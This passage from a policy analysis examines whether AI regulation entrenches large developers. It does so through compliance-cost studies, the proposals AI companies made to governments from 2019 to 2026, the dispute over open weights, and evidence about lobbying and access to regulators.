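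Even so, the study is good evidence against the claim that regulation always weighs most heavily on the smallest firms. It also suggests that the AI developers most at risk are those that have just crossed the coverage threshold. They lack both the exemption that smaller startups have and the specialist staff that a large firm like Google has. They may also be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

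### Forecasts for AI laws

The best-known cost figures for the EU's AI Act are predictions from 2021, three years before the act became law. In a study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies estimated the costs for a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, that cost €170,000 to develop. Meeting the technical requirements would cost up to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The Commission's proposal gave a lower figure of €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking compliance.

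A larger cost was the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000–330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A startup with one €170,000 product would therefore spend more on the system than on the product. A company with ten such products could spread the set-up cost across them, at €19,300–33,000 each.

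In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, used these figures to argue that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could have to pay about €400,000, which would cut its profits by 40%. In September, some of the researchers behind the study replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5–15% of AI applications, and only to developers not already doing any of the required work. If spending were spread evenly across applications, their figures would imply an extra cost of 0.9–2.6% of all AI development spending.

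The two sides were answering different questions, since costs can be small on average across the economy and still ruin a startup that sells a single high-risk product. The reply therefore answers the €31 billion figure well but only partly addresses the concern about small firms. Neither side could check its prediction against experience, and it may be a long time before anyone can. The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

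The 2021 figures are also of little use to legislators considering frontier models, because the EU added its duties for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act exempts free, openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so developers below that level have fewer duties if they release openly.

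Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the list of signatories gives a little evidence of how firms see the burden. By August 2025 it included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with much smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The smaller firms evidently found the code acceptable, but most of them were agreeing to much less than OpenAI was, because the safety chapter binds only developers of models with systemic risk. The list also doesn't show how much compliance costs.

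California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but no published study appears to have measured its costs to developers or its effect on competition. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a developer needed a compliance team of 20 people, at the $300,000 each assumed earlier, the team would cost $6 million a year, which gives a rough upper bound of 1.2% of revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover, so its fines are more likely to change a company's behaviour.

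Even good data may not soon show how SB 53 affects competition, because its main duties cover only a handful of companies, whereas the GDPR studies drew on thousands of websites and millions of apps. If one of ten covered developers stopped releasing models, a statistician could not tell whether the cause was the law or a lack of money.

### What would count against the entrenchment argument

The critics' claim that a mandate entrenches large firms can be tested. If it is right, smaller firms covered by the rule should lose ground to larger ones, compared with similar firms outside it. While regulators are enforcing the rule, the loss should also last beyond the first months of adjustment. Thomas's drug study comes closest to showing this. The vendor study shows that smaller firms lost ground but does not show that the loss lasted, and the app and investment studies show fewer newcomers but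 not who gained.

A hosted stage would allow a more direct test. The argument about delay would fail if, after two years of a compulsory six-month stage that developers obeyed, American open-weight models were still only about six months behind the best closed ones. The cost argument would fail if the smallest covered developers spent no larger a share of their budgets on compliance than the largest.

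Other results would be less informative than they look. If every developer released fewer models but market shares stayed the same, the rule would have burdened developers without entrenching large firms. Thriving startups below the threshold would show that the exemption worked for them, but not that they could afford the compliance costs of outgrowing it, so researchers would need to check whether developers were stopping just short of the threshold. Trebbi and colleagues cite studies, mostly European, in which size-based rules left too many small firms and too few mid-sized ones. A cluster of AI developers just below the threshold would support the critics even if none of those developers had spent anything on compliance.

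## What AI companies have asked governments for, 2019 to 2026

Carpenter's test for capture requires intent as well as effect. Studies of other industries can show that a rule favoured large firms, but not what AI companies intend. The best public evidence of their intent is their requests to governments. Since 2019 they have asked for licences, tests, disclosure rules and the removal of state laws. The main public proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include a compulsory hosted stage, though Microsoft came close to proposing one in 2023.

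These requests have three common explanations. The barrier explanation is that firms want rules that keep competitors out. If so, large closed developers should support costly duties wherever a legislature proposes them, oppose exemptions for competitors, and push hardest for limits on publishing model weights. The risk explanation is that firms believe their models could be dangerous. If so, they should accept limits on their own products, ask for more limits as models become more capable, and keep asking when no stricter law is expected. The mild-law explanation is that firms expect some regulation and want the least demanding version, preferably one federal law instead of many state laws. If so, they should support a law when a stricter one is expected, and attach conditions to their support.

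### Staging without a law

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own replica of the full model.

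OpenAI asked little of governments at the time. It suggested that they monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically and measure how fast capabilities were improving, but it did not ask them to impose staged release on other developers.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an API. It said that the income would pay for research, that few small organisations could run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond more easily to misuse. Because these reasons were partly commercial, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 is better evidence that it took the risks seriously. It had no paid service to protect at the time, and many researchers criticised the decision.

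### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted independent audits, and he said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. IBM's Christina Montgomery, testifying at the same hearing, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

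Nine days later Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint that called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. Licensing the data centres was the closest any of these companies came to proposing a hosting requirement, because a model that anyone could download would soon run on unlicensed machines. Microsoft also owned one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so the proposal fits the barrier explanation well.

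*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI had therefore argued for a lighter law in the EU, where legislators were already drafting one, within about a year of calling for a licensing agency in the United States, where legislators had hardly begun.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the licensing idea further that July. Its 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although a note says that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, which might extend to licences for deploying frontier models or even for developing them. A risk assessment would determine whether a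 developer could release each model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. A regulator could use such a system to require a hosted period for a worrying model, but the proposal would not have required one for every model.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons for regulating, so open release was central to their concern. They also warned that such regulation could reduce competition and might be captured by industry. A company planning to use licensing as a barrier would have little reason to publicise that danger, but the warning may have come from the majority of authors who did not work for AI companies.

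Open-source developers quickly objected. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who had given feedback on the paper, argued in a July essay that controls on models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other organisations asked the EU to keep the AI Act from burdening open-source developers. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, of lobbying in a way that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models and stood to lose from licensing.

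### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The bill required neither a licence nor a hosted stage, so it was milder than what Altman had described to the Senate in 2023.

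OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision and that Congress was not acting. Google and Meta also objected. Meta argued that the liability rules would discourage developers from publishing weights. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill as a threat to small companies, although its cost threshold exempted nearly all of them.

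Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency from the bill and to penalise developers for harm that occurred rather than for inadequate precautions. After Wiener accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain and did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including some whose employers were lobbying against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because its thresholds ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

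The barrier explanation fits poorly here. OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, though Meta expected it to burden open-weight developers and a firm that wanted to burden those competitors had reason to support it. The risk explanation fits OpenAI's opposition only slightly better, because the company had asked for stronger oversight 15 months earlier, when its models were less capable. Kwon's appeal to Congress fits the mild-law explanation, since Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

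### Disclosure in California, pre-emption in Washington

In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked for pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. OpenAI proposed in March that AI developers work with the federal government voluntarily and receive relief from state rules in return. It also described DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, as state-controlled, and suggested that the United States and its allies ban some Chinese-produced models on security grounds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

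Republicans in the House of Representatives then tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

That month Anthropic published its own transparency proposal, which would have required large developers to disclose how they managed catastrophic risks. According to PPC Land, a news site that covers the marketing industry, it applied to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. Anthropic has since raised the revenue figure to $500 million. A firm trying to burden slightly smaller competitors would have had reason to keep the figure low.

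On 8 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a disclosure bill and the milder successor to SB 1047, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have let OpenAI use agreements it had already made to satisfy any new Californian law.

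In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), lists SB 53 among the state laws OpenAI has supported. That may fairly describe the company's position after the law passed, but Lehane omits its request for an alternative route to compliance.

### The blueprints of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft. Politico called the change the industry's latest victory. If the industry had wanted slow government reviews as a barrier to entry, it would not have counted a shorter review as a success.

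The same day, OpenAI asked Congress for stricter rules than the order's in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Independent auditors would check large developers every year, and companies would have to report serious incidents. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release or delay it past a deadline. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

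The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies the lack of a power to block as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's approach. Ball liked that omission. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes him as calling the plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified settings, would not turn into a licensing regime.

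OpenAI wrote that federal legislation should not lock "today's industry structure into law", and it asked for duties aimed only at the most capable systems. In a less noticed request, it asked that federal agencies be required to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Evaluators would examine each system as deployed, together with its safeguards. This could favour hosted models, because an API comes with its developer's safeguards. An agency that downloaded a model would have to add its own and might then need a separate evaluation. It could avoid some of this work by buying access from OpenAI.

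Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published the same month, proposed an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Every company that had developed a frontier model would join. Membership could depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations until the regulator had a test based on what a model could do. Members would publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits, and declare before each major release that they had followed their own rules. Auditors' final reports would go to the regulator confidentially, and only after the company had had a chance to fix the problems. OpenAI, by contrast, would have developers disclose CAISI's findings, and Anthropic would have independent evaluators publish their reviews.

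Anthropic's framework would give government the most power of the three, but Anthropic presents the power to block releases as a range of options and accepts that legislators might begin with a lighter one. That could mean, for example, that a regulator has to go to court before imposing any penalty. Anthropic also sets stricter conditions for pre-emption. It wants Congress to override state law only after passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and only on the matters that federal law covers. A company following the federal rules could still face claims under state law.

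The difference between Google's and Anthropic's thresholds matters most to a small company that reaches the frontier. Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to join the regulator Google proposed and help pay for it. Anthropic's framework would exempt the startup because it falls below both financial limits, even though Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of Google's.

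In July Hassabis went further than Google's paper had. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an industry-funded standards body with a mostly independent board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Trump's order. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. This requirement, which would apply to open and closed models from every country, amounts to a form of licensing by an industry-funded body.

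Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this with Amodei's request for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration and Altman's for an international forum modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. All three executives wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, and none asked for broad controls on AI. Axios also notes that their companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and government specialists that certification would require, and that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

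The table lists the main requests. All would have limited the heaviest duties to large or highly capable developers, except OpenAI's in 2019 and 2025, which would have imposed no new release duties.

| Date | Source of the request | What it asked for | Could the government or regulator block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, on GPT-2 | Government monitoring of AI's progress and effects | No |
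| May 2023 | Altman | An agency to license the most capable AI | Yes |
| May 2023 | Microsoft | Licences for capable models and their data centres | Yes |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership and relief from state law | No |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Compulsory disclosure | No |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory testing and audits, with pre-emption | No |
| June 2026 | Google | Industry-funded regulator, audits and declarations | Left mostly to the regulator's rules |
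| June 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory testing, disclosure and outside evaluation | Yes, among several options |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Voluntary tests, later a compulsory pass | Yes, in the later stage |

After the three companies published their blueprints, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that no existing law or proposal would require developers to adopt adequate safety practices. If the group is right, the companies were competing to define a fairly lenient rule.

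### The dispute over open weights

The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 appeared eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter on X, though Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft shepherded it. The signatories, including Nvidia, conceded that developers lose control of published weights and cannot easily trace or reverse altered versions. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

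Many of them had a commercial interest in the subject. Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies run open models, and Microsoft rents out machines to run them. In 2023 Microsoft wanted governments to license capable models and data centres. By 2026 its cloud customers could choose from many open models, and a restriction on weights would have reduced its business.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 original signatories to the open-weights letter and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, were missing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. The list had grown to 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison, but Anthropic still refused to sign. Amodei accepted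 much of what the letter said about competition and customer choice, but disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

The late signatures are hard to interpret. OpenAI had a reason to sign, since it had released open-weight models in 2025. But it waited until most of the industry had signed, and by then it was being criticised for not signing. Signing also committed it to little, because a company could endorse every sentence of the letter and still want compulsory tests for the most capable models, as OpenAI did.

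A more serious allegation is that AI labs lobbied privately for a ban on open-source models. PPC Land relays an Axios report, published four days before the letter, in which an unnamed source said that leading labs or their allies had urged officials to impose one, raising the idea again every three to five months. Such a ban would be a far higher barrier than an API-first rule. The source named no company, and "allies" could include people acting without any lab's instruction. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. Public documents cannot settle the matter, because a company that wanted to ban its competitors' products would have good reason to keep the request out of its policy papers.

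Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* presents Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter as one of several disputes that had isolated the company, including its fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A company interested only in profit might have signed, as Anthropic's two biggest closed competitors did, to avoid the bad publicity. But Anthropic also had more to lose from cheap open models than Google, which earns most of its money from other businesses.

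On 28 July a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many of them own shares in their employers and would lose money if progress slowed, so the letter is fairly good evidence that staff are sincerely concerned about risk, whatever their companies' lobbyists are asking for.

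### Autumn 2026

OpenAI's statements on state law changed between July and September. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should pass similar laws and leave technical reviews to federal experts. He warned of "policy creep" and of a patchwork of state laws that would drain money from startups. On 9 September he endorsed four more Californian bills. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, another would set standards for AI auditors, and the other two dealt with children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

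Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills but had reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities. This is what we would expect if the risk explanation were right. But all four bills had already passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor, so the endorsement came too late to strengthen their text. Lehane still said that the same work belonged at the federal level.

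The September statement was also OpenAI's clearest attempt to answer the charge that it was seeking a barrier to competitors. Lehane asked for compulsory rules on a handful of well-funded laboratories and said they should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. If he is right, a rule confined to the frontier would do little to protect OpenAI from open models.

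On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Twenty days earlier OpenAI had said that voluntary commitments were not enough, given the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

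The federal bills of November and December would go further than most of the companies had asked. They include a power to block dangerous models, which OpenAI had left out of its June blueprint. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the bills would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI had requested an override and Anthropic would accept one under strict conditions. The MONITOR Act would create roughly the licensing system that Altman recommended in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

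The SAFE AI Act would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. This is close in principle to what both companies now say they want. Lehane called in September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Amodei has proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, even if OpenAI would have designed it somewhat differently, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

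In July, OpenAI's Lehane had described many provisions of a milder bill, the original FRONTIER Act, as thoughtful and worthy of support. Hashim thought Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, was much weaker than that bill. Both companies have therefore asked for more in their general statements than in some of the legislative text they have backed or written.

### Money for campaigns

Some people in the industry have funded election campaigns to get fewer rules. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it was not funding the group. Leading the Future favours a single national framework over state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who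 had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-AI law, as a state legislator. Meta set up separate committees to support candidates in state elections who opposed strict AI laws.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On initial figures, the best-funded group opposing state regulation had at least five times that amount. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis by Irwin, who expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms.

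A company that feared AI and a company that wanted to burden its competitors would both pay for stricter rules, so Anthropic's donation is not evidence of which motive it had. The donations to Leading the Future are more informative. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and has opposed both strict state laws and limits on open weights, so its donation is consistent with opposing barriers to entry. Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders want regulation as a barrier, since he was paying to defeat candidates who supported regulation.

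### How the explanations fare

The barrier explanation is a poor general account of what AI companies want. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, both signed the open-weights letter, and almost every compulsory scheme the leading developers have proposed exempts smaller firms. Ball has argued that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind. The AI record since 2024 mostly supports this, but Altman's and Microsoft's licensing proposals are clear exceptions. One arguable exception outside AI came in 2021, when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that large platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook had already spent heavily to build such systems.

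The explanation works better for foreign competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic wants action against industrial-scale distillation. OpenAI has also proposed bans on some Chinese models. These measures would hurt the developers of the strongest open-weight models more than a short hosted stage would. An exemption for American startups is not evidence against a wish to hold back Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Amodei defends chip controls as a way to keep authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, and he may be sincere. But chip controls are also where his security argument and Anthropic's commercial interest coincide most closely.

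Anthropic's record fits the risk explanation best. It moved from qualified approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53, and in June 2026 it said that transparency alone was no longer enough, so its demands grew as models became more capable. It also proposed powers that a government could use against its own products, and it opposed pre-emption when a weak federal law would have suited it. The main difficulties for this explanation are the leaked draft and an episode in June when, according to Axios, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had flagged, and the government responded with export controls. Anthropic may believe in the danger in general and still play it down when its own revenue is at stake.

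The risk explanation only partly fits OpenAI. Its models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, yet it went from publicly requesting a licensing agency to requesting a voluntary partnership. It might have come to fear a Chinese lead more than an accident, in which case the change would be sincere. But the mild-law explanation accounts for more of the details, including the lobbying in Brussels, the opposition to SB 1047, the attempt to make existing agreements count as compliance in California, and a federal testing body with no power to stop a launch. It also explains why OpenAI turned towards compulsory federal rules in 2026, after California and New York had legislated and while Illinois was following. It does not easily explain Altman's 2023 testimony, because no state was then close to passing anything as strict as he proposed.

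Google's paper also fits the mild-law explanation, because it proposes confidential audits and a regulator with industry representatives on its board. Hassabis's plan does not fit, because it would make a pass compulsory. Anyone looking for industry influence on the coming federal law should therefore watch for provisions that weaken it, such as a reviewer with no power to refuse approval or a clause that overrides stronger state laws. These provisions deserve at least as much attention as a hosted stage, which none of these companies has publicly requested.

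## Who influences the rules and their enforcement

Officials do much of the work of setting thresholds and approving releases in private, so companies' published requests reveal little about it. To show capture by Carpenter's standard, a critic needs evidence that the industry meant to shift a policy, that its efforts plausibly did so, and that the public was worse off as a result. Evidence about AI policy usually covers only one or two of these points.

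### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked on American policy, but four interviews were with experts in Britain or the EU. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which were important for AI.

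| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
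| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough commercial progress to want legal barriers, but their revenue has grown so much since early 2024 that this reason no longer holds. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable argument for frontier models.

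A former congressional staffer described something closer to the critics' worry about a hosted stage, saying that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to match them. The staffer also said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room. A coverage threshold is one such detail, because a developer knows how much computing power its next model will use and can tell whether a proposed number would cover it, while a legislator usually has to ask.

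The counts measure how many interviews named a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so companies had no chance to dispute the accounts. They also asked only about harmful influence by companies. Other groups may also want to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies among those whose interests AI threatens. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results as showing that it had.

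A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger language, mapping what it calls industry interference and government complicity. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the most common industry narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. This matches the direction of pressure described in the interviews. But the study also counts violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law as a mechanism of capture. This standard is looser than Carpenter's, because a company can break a rule without persuading anyone to change it.

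### Access in Brussels

The EU offers clearer examples of companies trying to change a threshold or an exemption. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising the computing-power threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official once known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

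The intent here is plain, but Mistral was a startup that published model weights, and it was trying to escape a burden rather than impose one on competitors. It got at most part of what it wanted, since the act's exemption for open models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. Whether the public lost depends on how dangerous the exempt models are, which we cannot judge from the lobbying.

Large companies had plenty of access too. Another interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with the AI industry. These meetings were opportunities to influence policy, but the figure does not separate large companies from small ones.

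Independent experts later drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Commission invited nearly 1,000 participants to comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the people leading the work, because they would have to follow the code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave big technology companies privileged access, while others had little chance to speak.

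The drafts are public, so outsiders can see what changed. In the third, from March 2025, the drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of additional risks that they might consider. This reduced developers' work, and civil society groups objected. To call it capture, a critic would have to show that companies sought the change, that the drafters made it for that reason, and that the public is worse off. The drafters might have made the change because they thought other laws dealt with discrimination better. Although the workshops are good evidence that access was unequal, they provide little evidence of how that access affected the drafts.

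### What companies put in writing

American agencies often invite written comments before they issue a rule or guidance. Scholars have worried that companies might use this process for "information capture", which means overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited, checked samples by hand, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

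For their length, comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from every other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from governments, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did.

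Tran and colleagues also looked for commenters who cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of these self-citations. The 38 comprised 13 advocacy groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so self-promotion was a habit of particular organisations rather than of industry as a whole.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations, but they do not show that companies have little influence. A developer may describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an official may give that description more weight than a dozen academic papers. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals have not led to final rules. The research they review on other fields is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate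 influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Written comments also leave a record that anyone can check. The most important American decisions about releasing models in 2026 produced no such record.

### June 2026: restrictions without a licensing law

Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any power to license models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to disable both for all users. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that officials lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June.

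Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. It said the government had requested the limit and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Officials were deciding what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The centre-left think tank, which is strongly critical of Trump, regards OpenAI's cooperation as voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kahn, who covers AI for a business magazine, also called the arrangement "essentially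 a licensing regime", with rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went.

The 12-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 was close to a government-imposed access stage, though the model was closed, so no release of weights was delayed. If a model's value halves every six months, as assumed earlier, the delay cost OpenAI less than 5% of GPT-5.6's value, and the 18 days that Fable spent offline cost Anthropic about 7%. A large company can absorb such losses, but a startup with one product might not survive 18 days without revenue, especially if it did not know how long the shutdown would last.

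The June restrictions still fail the test of industry intent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted its own model restricted. The government acted against Anthropic after another company reported a way around Fable's safeguards, so information from industry did influence officials. But a responsible company should report a dangerous flaw, and doing so does not show that the company wanted to harm a competitor.

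Political favouritism may also influence enforcement. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the terms for military use of its models. The Center for American Progress sees a pattern of punishing opponents, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The controls ended within three weeks, which suggests that the parties settled a safety dispute, but could also mean that a threat had worked.

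### The unpublished framework

While the controls were ending, officials were already discussing standards with the companies that would have to meet them. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the government was working with leading AI labs on voluntary cybersecurity standards. Anthropic said it was helping to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Its first partners in that work included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI.

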